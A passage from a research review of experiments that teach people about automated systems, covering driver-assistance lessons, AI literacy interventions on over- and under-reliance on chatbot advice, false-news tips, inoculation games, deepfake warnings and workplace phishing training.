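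Singer and Jenness (2020, also described by DeGuzman) taught drivers about the same system under two names, calling it "AutonoDrive" in an optimistic lesson and "DriveAssist" in a more realistic one. Both lessons stated the system's limitations, but the AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to expect the car to manage situations beyond its abilities, and they kept their hands off the wheel for longer on the road. The format of the lesson, whether written, video or demonstration, made little difference to what drivers knew. Because the name and the tone changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

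These findings suggest why advertising could undo a lesson, although none of the experiments used real advertisements. Advertisements usually reach people before any lesson does, and they give the general impression that the car can drive well. A lesson on limitations adds exceptions, and a driver who forgets one, or meets a situation the lesson didn't cover, falls back on the general belief. The lesson also happens only once, while the advertisement may run for months and the product name stays on the controls. Legal limits on product names would remove one of these influences, but drivers would still see the car perform as advertised on most trips.

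### Months of ordinary driving

Drivers in the Pennsylvania simulator were told to switch the system off at its limits. They met six limitations in about 20 minutes in the first experiment and nine in about 30 minutes in the second. In DeGuzman's simulator, a hazard came about every three minutes. Drivers in such tests expect trouble and know they are being watched, so they probably pay more attention than they would on their way to work. But they also cannot be hurt, so they have less reason to be careful. In DeGuzman's experiment, a collision made no sound and appeared only as two overlapping cars. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

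How often ordinary drivers encounter a limitation is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues in Pennsylvania cite 2022 road tests of five partial automation systems, in which something went wrong about every eight miles, usually with the steering. But in DeGuzman's online study, only three of the 25 people who used the systems between the two sessions reported encountering a limitation. Trained testers may notice faults that drivers correct without thinking. If so, drivers get less practice at recognising failures than they could.

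The longest follow-up in these experiments came nine weeks after the lesson and consisted of questions about video clips. Carney and colleagues studied owners after six months, but they compared those owners with people who had just had a lesson, so their study cannot show how long a lesson's effects last. None of these experiments shows whether the responsibility group's shorter glances would last through months of trouble-free commuting. Hi-Drive also stopped measuring on the day of its courses. A carmaker could test how long the effects last by offering a lesson to a random half of its buyers when they collect the car, then comparing how long each half looks away from the road, and where they use the system, over the following year.

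## Experiments that teach people about AI

Lessons about AI are easier to test than lessons about driver assistance because researchers can decide in advance which answers will be wrong, show everyone the same answers and count how often people accept them, without risking a crash. But only some of the experiments measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. The recent ones that measure both offer little evidence that a few minutes of reading makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

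### Short texts and warnings

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text about ChatGPT on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen read the full text, which took a little over four minutes. It explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave tips on using it, and listed its weaknesses with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only the opening, which described what ChatGPT is and does well. All the pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and four of the solutions were wrong. Pupils could adopt ChatGPT's answer or pick another from a list of four.

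Overall, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the full text adopted 48.7% and the others 55.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the full-text group rejected 36.8% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

The published averages imply that the text's effect on over-reliance lies between a fall of 27 percentage points and a rise of 13, so the trial is too small to show that such a text cannot reduce over-reliance. There is better evidence that the text made pupils reject more good answers, though that interval is also wide (2 to 33 points).

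Calculated from the group averages, d′ was 0.73 for the pupils who read only the opening and 0.37 for those who read everything. Response bias moved away from acceptance, from −0.51 to −0.15. The fall in d′ may be due to chance, but the pattern resembles the effect of the general warning in the worked example, which made the user warier but no more discerning. Puppart and Aru doubt that general wariness explains the result, because an aversion to ChatGPT should also have reduced over-reliance. Over-reliance did fall by 7 points, though, and 36 pupils are too few to distinguish that from no change.

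The content of the text may explain the result. It listed mathematical and logical reasoning among ChatGPT's weaknesses, and all eight puzzles were about maths and logic. Pupils therefore had a reason to doubt every suggestion but little help in finding the four bad ones. The text did advise them to look at ChatGPT's reasoning, where the errors could be found. One solution gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils adopted its answer.

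Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong suggestions from ChatGPT, which Puppart and Aru link to slower, more analytical thinking. But they also rejected more correct suggestions, so they seem to have been more likely to reject suggestions in general.

Five more pupils received the full text but read it in under 30 seconds, and Puppart and Aru excluded them from the analysis. That makes sense in a test of how the text affects people who read it. But these five were about a fifth of the pupils who received it, and the overall effect of a public campaign also depends on people who barely read the material.

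Puppart and Aru contrast their result with two earlier, more encouraging ones. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text significantly reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI model performs worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Chiang and Yin also told readers when the model would do worse, so readers could apply the warning to some cases and not others.

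Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a plain instruction to be sceptical. Their 131 participants, some in a laboratory in Paderborn and some online, sorted images into two categories. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out. Everyone first did the task alone, then repeated it on another day with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made up the advice, which let them control how often it was right. Its accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Over the whole session, about 20% of the advice was wrong.

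Both groups heard that the AI was good but could make mistakes. One group also heard that some of its errors are obvious to people and that intuition is useful for spotting others, so participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% in the other group, and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 85.9%. These rates give a d′, which measures how well participants told good advice from bad, of 1.19 with the sceptical instruction and 1.17 without it.

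The paper's abstract says that the instruction "worsens" performance, but its discussion section describes no change with a small tendency to worsen, which fits the numbers better. The AI advice improved people's sorting of the images by 0.85 d′ in the sceptical group and 0.89 d′ in the other, with overlapping intervals. The instruction helped in only one of the experiment's four versions. The comparison group also knew that the AI could err, so the experiment compared a stronger warning with a weaker one and cannot show what happens to people who get no warning.

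Peters and Scharlau see a parallel with chatbot disclaimers, for which the evidence is mixed. They cite one study in which a disclaimer shown before the conversation did not change users' attitudes to the chatbot's answers, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance.

A warning can also describe one particular weakness. Ventura and colleagues compared five introductions to their skin-lesion tool. One contained no example predictions. Three showed high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The last also explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a lot.

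The effect on case-by-case ratings was small and inconsistent, and appeared mainly when comparing people who learned about this weakness with people who saw no examples. Whether the examples showed the model confident or unsure made no difference. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants never found out whether a prediction had been right, so they had little to learn from.

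Ventura and colleagues emphasise that the set of 15 cases a person saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. For case-by-case trust, the set of cases explained about 31% and the introduction about 3%. Part of this gap arises because they defined calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the tool's actual performance, mostly on the cases that person saw, so two people who give identical ratings can have different calibration scores if they saw different cases. For the ratings alone, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

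*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes two experiments, with 470 and 604 participants, in which people watched short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had capacities such as memory and intentions. The videos had mixed effects on how much people relied on the models' answers.

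### Longer and more active lessons

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail, and discussed common problems in the models' answers. In small groups they then took a goal and a ready-made prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. They did not practise the kind of science problem on which the researchers later tested them.

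Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 who had attended and 40 who had not, worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% compared with 79.2%), but that difference was not significant. When they accepted a weak prompt, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. Their verdicts on the answers also better matched the quality of the prompts. Their final score was slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

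This looks more like an ability to tell good prompts from weak ones than general wariness, but the evidence is not conclusive. The d′ for that ability was 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the other, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.15). One result suggests that the workshop taught pupils to write better prompts, a skill they need if refusing a suggestion is to help them. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers were worse by about 4 points out of 20, while workshop pupils' answers were no worse.

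Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, for instance in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If less keen pupils were more likely to miss it, the remaining workshop group would look better than it should. The experiment also measures acceptance of prompts, which is related to, but different from, acceptance of wrong answers.

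*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more unusual lesson, a game of about 15 minutes called LLMimic in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally picks which of two acceptable answers a reward model (a program that scores answers) would score higher. Wrong choices raise the player's "loss", the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The game also shows how models pick up stereotypes and how they use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

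Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Afterwards, the players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 among the viewers, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 among the players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the viewers. The researchers suggest that trust fell because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

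Each participant then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and favoured certain "featured" ones. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among the players than among the viewers (odds ratio 0.58, CI 0.35 to 0.96). The chatbot that asked for money without a cause persuaded 32.4% of the viewers. If the average effect applied to that chatbot, it would have persuaded about 22% of the players. Participants knew that no money would change hands.

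The players were less likely to be persuaded in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance that blocks legitimate persuasion too. They also see some signs of discernment, because among people who agreed to pay, players pledged more to the charity than viewers did ($72 versus $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and those for the chatbot with no cause probably cover no more than about 15 people in each group.

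Neither self-rated literacy nor trust predicted who was persuaded, so the rise in literacy scores does not explain the effect. The game may have worked because it showed people persuasion techniques that the chatbots then used on them. Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the lesson and did no follow-up.

Teaching people how to use AI can also help them learn more with it. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* describes a randomised trial with econometrics students at a selective Chilean university, who had an AI assistant built for their course. Encouraging students to use the assistant did not improve their midterm results, but guidance on using it to learn raised final-exam results by 0.21 standard deviations. The trial did not measure whether students accepted the assistant's wrong answers.

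The best-designed test of calibration has no published results yet. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, registered a trial with 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China. Xiong randomly assigned 24 classes to four groups, which took a career-planning course with or without a chatbot, and with or without a five-step procedure for making decisions. Over four weekly 45-minute sessions, the prompts for the procedure gradually became shorter, so by the end students had to remember most of it.

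One of the two main tests gives students ten pieces of AI advice. Some are correct, while others contain a factual error, overlook a constraint, conflict with the person's values or rest on too little information. Students earn credit only if they respond to the advice appropriately, reach a fitting judgment and explain it properly. Because everyone gets the same advice, the test can separate students who reject only bad advice from students who reject advice in general.

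The trial has two weaknesses to keep in mind when the results appear. Xiong registered it on 30 August 2026, months after collecting the data, so readers can't use the registry to check that the outcomes were chosen before the results were known. Students also dropped out at different rates across the groups. In the advice test, 114 of the 120 students who had both the chatbot and the procedure took part, compared with 103 of the 120 who had the chatbot alone.

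### Why the results differ

| Study | People and lesson | Task | Wrong advice | Over-reliance, taught vs comparison group | Under-reliance, taught vs comparison group | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 36 pupils; 4-minute text | Maths puzzles | 50% | 48.7% vs 55.9% (not significant) | 36.8% vs 19.1% | Same session |
| Peters and Scharlau | 131 adults; sceptical instruction | Sorting images | 20% | 44.2% vs 46.0% (no real difference) | 14.9% vs 14.1% (no real difference) | Same session |
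| Ventura and colleagues | 418 adults; introduction with a limitation | Rating predictions on skin lesions | Varied by set | Not measured | Not measured | Same session |
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 pupils; 2-hour workshop | Science problems with a chatbot | Half the suggested prompts weak | Weak prompts accepted: 51.5% vs 66.7% | Good prompts rejected: 25.6% vs 20.8% (not significant) | 2 days later |
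| Fan and colleagues | 274 adults; 15-minute game | Resisting a persuasive chatbot | None as such | Odds of being persuaded 42% lower | Not measured, but fewer agreed to the charity appeal | Same session |
| Xiong | 480 students; four 45-minute sessions | Judging career advice | Several kinds among ten items | No results yet | No results yet | After the prompts ended |

A lesson can look good or bad depending on which error the evaluator counts. If Puppart and Aru had measured only over-reliance, their text would have looked harmless and perhaps slightly useful. How a lesson looks also depends on how often the AI's advice is wrong. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, an earlier plan for an experiment on AI literacy and programming advice, describes a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI handed over 14.1 percentage points more decisions to it. The AI was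 mostly right, so the study gives little idea of what the readers would have done with bad advice.

The same thing can happen in experiments on how products display their advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays raised the share of decisions in which people relied on an AI appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%. People were no better at telling correct advice from flawed advice. The share rose because they followed the AI more often, and it was right 75% of the time.

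In a programming experiment reported in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025), people with higher AI literacy took less advice from AI. The difference was largest when the advice was bad, but it was not limited to bad advice. The experiment compared people who already differed in literacy, so it does not show what effect teaching would have. The results suggest that literacy can make people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad and also somewhat more wary of advice in general.

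People's own competence limits what a warning can achieve. When the Estonian pupils rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with 25% for a random pick from the four options. Pupils who rejected a correct suggestion could not solve the puzzle, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the list. Overall, the pupils solved 43% of the puzzles, while a pupil who adopted every suggestion would have solved half.

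Competence does not guarantee that people rely on AI well, either. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and lay participants answered questions with the help of AI suggestions. When shown only a correct AI label, the tutors still got 20.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 13.4% for the lay participants. The tutors may have rejected more suggestions because they were more confident in their own judgment. An explanation in words reduced under-reliance.

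The lessons also differed in whether learners found out if their decisions were right. The Estonian pupils and the people rating skin lesions did not. In Paderborn, people were told whether they were right during practice rounds without AI advice. In LLMimic, a wrong choice has an immediate consequence on the screen, and the French pupils could see a weak prompt produce a poor answer and try again. This feedback may have made these two lessons more effective, but they were also longer than the short texts. The researchers also measured different outcomes, and none compared the same lesson with and without feedback. In the Pennsylvania driving experiments, feedback on a quiz improved quiz scores but not decisions, so feedback may need to be about the decision to rely on the system.

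As in the surveys of drivers, self-ratings poorly predicted behaviour in all three experiments that compared the two. The Estonian pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but then rejected more of its correct answers. In the French school, neither pupils' views of AI nor their ratings of their own thinking skills predicted how they used the chatbot or how well they did.

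### How lessons about limits go out of date

The Estonian text warned that ChatGPT can get even simple maths and logic wrong. That was true in October 2024, when GPT-4o failed puzzles meant for pupils of about 13, but AI has changed quickly since. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a reasoning test. In March 2026, people could solve every environment in it, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version of the test and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. A lesson written in March could truthfully have said that AI fails at puzzles people can solve, but someone who still believed it in November would have been misinformed.

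In the worked example, a blunt warning became worse advice as the system improved, and the Estonian results allow a rough calculation of how much worse. Suppose that pupils keep accepting and rejecting suggestions at the rates in the trial, while the share of correct suggestions, p, changes. The share of suggestions that they handle correctly is then

0.632p + 0.513(1 − p) with the full text, and

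0.809p + 0.441(1 − p) with only the opening.

Pupils given the full text do better than the others only if ChatGPT is right less than about 29% of the time. When it is right 50% of the time, as in the trial, pupils with the full text handle 57% of the suggestions correctly and the others 63%. At 95% the figures are 63% and 79%, so the warning's disadvantage grows from about 6 percentage points to about 16. The calculation treats the trial's uncertain averages as exact, and real users would probably notice some of the improvement in ChatGPT's accuracy.

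People may be slow to notice that a system has improved, or may notice it in one way and not another. In the Paderborn experiment, trust fell when the AI's advice got worse and did not recover when the advice became good again, although performance did. Many people also use several systems of different quality, and a free or older chatbot may have weaknesses that the best models no longer have. A lesson on limits should therefore name the system and give a date, just as a lesson on lane-keeping should name the car.

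Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe ChatGPT's strengths and the tasks on which it far outperforms people. Such a list should stay accurate longer than a list of weaknesses, because improvements in the models make the list of strengths incomplete but not false. But a list of strengths alone does not protect people from the errors that remain.

Some of what these lessons teach holds however capable the model is, such as the fact that an AI system lacks information nobody has given it. The *Beneficial Mistrust* plan describes a coding assistant that has not been given a data file and therefore guesses the names of its columns. Even the most likely guess can be wrong. A better model will guess better, and newer tools may open the file, but neither can use a fact that only the user knows. The French workshop taught something similar by having pupils check whether a prompt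 matched the task, and it has the best evidence of changed behaviour among the lessons with available results. Two of the flaws in Xiong's test, advice that overlooks a constraint and advice that conflicts with a person's values, also involve missing information, because the student can know things about those constraints and values that the chatbot has not been told.

Lessons about stakes also stay useful as models change. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a course in which learners decide whether to accept each AI output, verify it or escalate it to a human expert. They practise by sorting tasks by risk, from a birthday poem at the low end to a contract clause at the high end. The stakes of these tasks stay the same however good the model is. But how much checking a contract clause deserves also depends on how often the model is wrong, so learners still need to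 look up the current error rate for high-stakes tasks. The course's lessons on particular tools for music, images and video will go out of date much sooner.

Komissarov argues that telling people about AI errors is not enough and that learners must experience being fooled, an idea borrowed from research on inoculating people against false news. Komissarov describes learners who begin by accepting AI output uncritically, become disillusioned after it lets them down, and end with trust that varies by task. The evidence is informal observation of the author's own classes, and Komissarov says that nobody has tested the idea for AI. Some learners could also stop at disillusionment. Puppart and Aru cite earlier research in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes came to avoid it even when it was right. A lesson that lets learners be fooled would also need to show them the system succeeding,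 preferably in the version they will go on to use.

Teachers could also show people how to update what they know. Someone who asks a new chatbot a few questions from their own job, where they can judge the answers, gets a small sample of its current reliability. If it answers 10 such questions correctly, its true error rate on similar ones could still be as high as about 26%, so this test cannot replace checking answers when the stakes are high. But unlike a printed list of weaknesses, it measures the system the person is using, on the day they use it. None of these experiments taught people to test a system this way.

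## Experiments that teach people to spot false news and phishing

Researchers have tested lessons about false news, manipulated videos and phishing on far more people than most lessons about AI, often thousands at a time. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Spotting these deceptions resembles judging an AI's answers, because people have to accept the good items and reject the bad ones. Believing a false headline corresponds to over-reliance and dismissing a true one to under-reliance, so the d′ formula works for headlines too.

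### Tips for spotting false news

In April 2017 Facebook put a list of tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. One tip was to be sceptical of headlines, since shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* describes three experiments, one in the United States and two in India, in which a random part of each sample saw such tips. All participants then rated the accuracy of headlines that had recently circulated, some of which fact-checkers had found false.

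| Sample | False headlines rated accurate, without → with tips | True headlines rated accurate, without → with tips | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 4,907 people online | 32% → 24% | 57% → 55% | 0.64 → 0.83 |
| India, 3,273 people online | 49% → 44% | 63% → 60% | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Rural northern India, 3,744 people face to face | 62%, no reliable change | 72%, no reliable change | about 0.28 |

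The last column applies the d′ formula to the percentages, as if each sample were one person. The Americans became warier and better at telling true headlines from false ones, while the online Indian sample mostly became warier. By the researchers' own measure, the gap between average ratings of true and false headlines, the tips improved discernment by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among Indians online.

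Rural Indians may have had little use for the tips. Only 11% of them used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online sample, and interviewers read the headlines aloud to them. Many people also did not absorb the tips. Afterwards, 66% of the Americans who saw the tips could answer questions about them, but only 28% of Indians in the online sample could.

Whether such tips help depends on how much false news a person sees. In the American sample, the tips stopped people believing about 8 in every 100 false headlines, but also made them doubt about 2 more in every 100 true ones. On those figures, the tips increase the number of correct judgments only if fewer than about 80% of the headlines a person sees are true, and for most people the share is probably higher. Using data on what Americans read online, the researchers estimated that the tips raise the share of stories judged correctly from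 62.9% to 64.6%. But this more favourable estimate depends on the tips slightly raising belief in news from the best-known outlets, for which the experiment found only weak evidence.

Similar tips do not always help. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, they made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

Online experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in 2022 compared six messages: two styles each of fact-check, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In the United States, five of the messages lowered belief in false claims, but four, including the sixth, raised doubts about true ones. Only the fact-checks improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. In Poland, no message improved this ability, and one style of news coverage made it worse. In Hong Kong, the messages had no significant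 effect on belief in true or false claims.

These results conflict less with the Facebook experiment than they seem to. About 290 Americans saw each message, too few to reliably detect a small gain. The tips most like Facebook's lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points on a four-point scale (CI 0.01 to 0.27), compared with 0.20 in the larger Facebook experiment.

People also start out more sceptical than campaigners tend to assume. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news (d = 1.12), but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A lesson that only makes people warier therefore strengthens their existing lean towards doubt, and it would do the same for many people who take advice from AI.

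Taking part in an experiment may itself make people more suspicious. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* describes the theory that people normally take what others tell them as true. Making them suspicious helps them catch lies but also leads them to mistake more true statements for lies. Someone scrolling through a feed may be less suspicious than someone a researcher has asked to rate headlines.

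### Inoculation games and videos

Inoculation teaches people about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language, before they encounter them. The best-known example is *Bad News*, an online game in which the player spreads disinformation to gain followers. In the first large test, which had no control group, more than 14,000 players rated news items before and after playing. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, players became somewhat better at telling reliable from unreliable items (d = 0.17), but their response bias, the general tendency to rate items as reliable or unreliable, shifted more than twice as much (d = 0.40). In a smaller experiment with a control group, players became much more suspicious but no better at telling reliable from unreliable items.

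These figures come from a method closely related to d′, in which researchers plot a curve of hits against false alarms at every level of strictness. People who discriminate better move to a higher curve, while people who only become stricter move along the same one. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used this method to reanalyse the existing experiments on *Bad News* and found better discrimination in only two cases. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a new test with Indian headlines, which found no improvement.

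In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and neither made people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which covered only eight studies.

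But another large analysis supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones.

The published summaries do not explain the difference. The two teams may have chosen different experiments or grouped the lessons differently. Van der Linden worked on the favourable analysis and helped run the first large test of *Bad News*, so agreement from an independent team would carry more weight. A third pooled analysis, which the American Psychological Association cited in a consensus statement, does not settle the matter either. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*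 (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises serious doubts about its methods.

In the less favourable analysis, financial incentives helped people tell true from false news without making them stricter. Prompts to think about accuracy, feedback and lessons about bias had no significant effect on either outcome. This suggests that many people can already tell true from false news better than they usually do, and that they partly lack the motivation to try. Low motivation is often an obstacle for road safety campaigns too.

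Tests that ask people to name a manipulation technique overstate how well these lessons work. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that inoculation clearly helps people recognise techniques when researchers ask about them directly. In a social media feed, however, the study found only limited effects on whether people noticed the techniques unprompted and stopped engaging with the posts.

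### Warnings about deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic computer-generated video of someone saying or doing something they never did. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a general warning that such videos exist. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched a fictional politician, played by an actor, call for doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of the actor and half saw a deepfake version, and a random half of each group saw the warning above the video.

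The warning raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the fake video and by 0.73 points for the real one. These increases did not differ significantly, so the warning made people doubt both videos about equally.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose. Among 1,925 viewers who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who said he had ever supported abortion access by 14.1 percentage points.

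The warning appeared directly above the video, so people could reasonably have taken it as a hint about that specific video. A news report read a week earlier might have had a weaker effect.

A more recent experiment only partly replicated the result. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed 275 Americans a fictional official apparently admitting to taking a bribe on video. A general warning did not make people more likely to think either the real or the fake video was a deepfake, but it did make them less sure of the official's guilt. On a scale from −3 to 3, the warning lowered average ratings of guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 for the fake video and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real one.

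The larger fall after the fake video looks as if people were telling fake from real, but the groups had only about 40 people each. A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference between the two falls, so the difference could be due to chance. People who were correctly and specifically warned that the video was a deepfake still tended to rely on what the official said in it.

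*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that, in an experiment with about 1,000 participants, warnings made people rate a deepfake as more likely to be fake and less reliable. Because these ratings cover only a deepfake, they don't show whether people would also have doubted a genuine video. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that warning labels do not enable people to look more closely and see the flaws themselves. If so, a label works only to the extent that people trust whoever attached it.

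More specific teaching may do better. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) found that specific tips helped people recognise misleading AI-generated images.

### Phishing lessons at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks on the link, a practice the security industry calls embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received one fake phishing email a month. The organisation randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking.

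Averaged over the trial's ten emails, the control group clicked 13.8% of the time and the trained groups 1.7 percentage points less often. Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (CI 5.0 to 13.7%), a real but small effect. The email itself mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about a change to holiday policy.

One reason for the small effect is that only people who clicked received a lesson, typically about 10% of staff in a given month. Another is that over half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Training worked better in earlier laboratory studies, where volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on it.

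Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who started one but did not finish. This may be partly because careful people are more likely to finish a lesson, but employees who finished a static page did no better than those who closed it, which suggests that carefulness is not the whole explanation. The researchers did not assign anyone to finish, so requiring everyone to do so might not produce the same gain.

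*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result from a year of continuous simulations with immediate feedback. The share of successful phishing attempts fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The report says susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. But these figures show change over time, without a comparison to untrained staff. At UC San Diego Health, the most effective email got about 17 times as many clicks as the least effective one, so a fall of this size could come from sending emails that were easier to spot, even if nobody learned anything.

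Large trials of phishing training with control groups have generally found little benefit. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training could even make them more susceptible. Employees' reports of suspicious emails did help the company detect new attacks quickly, though.

In a later, smaller study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little but, according to Ho and colleagues, no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again. The training could also make people overconfident.

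Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied what makes some lessons better than others, using records of 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

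Lessons that covered emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed this effect. Lessons that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. Employees who engaged with the lesson were also more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people. These findings rely on statistical adjustment of existing records, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

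The UC San Diego Health trial counted clicks on fake emails, but not how often employees ignored genuine ones. It therefore couldn't distinguish employees who had learned to spot fakes from those who had become more reluctant to click on any email. The trial measured the equivalent of over-reliance, but the lessons' effect on under-reliance is unknown.

### How often lessons improve discrimination, and for how long

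Most of these experiments did not clearly improve people's ability to tell real content from fake. Facebook's tips improved it in two of three samples, fact-checks improved it in the United States but not in Poland, and pooled analyses of inoculation have conflicting results. General warnings about deepfakes did not reliably help people distinguish real videos from fake ones. Advice on what to look for seems to work better than a general warning, but the results for marked-up phishing emails show that pointing out warning signs is not always enough.

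The gains that did appear faded within weeks or months.

| Lesson | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's tips, United States | Gap between ratings of true and false headlines wider by 0.146 points | Wider by 0.050 points after about three weeks |
| Facebook's tips, India online | Gap wider by 0.063 points | No measurable effect within about a month |
| Fact-checks, tips and news coverage, United States, 2022 | Less belief in false claims, more doubt about true ones | No effect after one week |
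| Security awareness lessons in earlier studies | Better quiz scores | Back to the starting level after four to five months, or after one month in one study |

Three weeks after Americans saw the tips, their extra doubt about true headlines was no longer measurable, but some of their extra doubt about false ones remained. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an early rise in general suspicion may matter less than it first appears.

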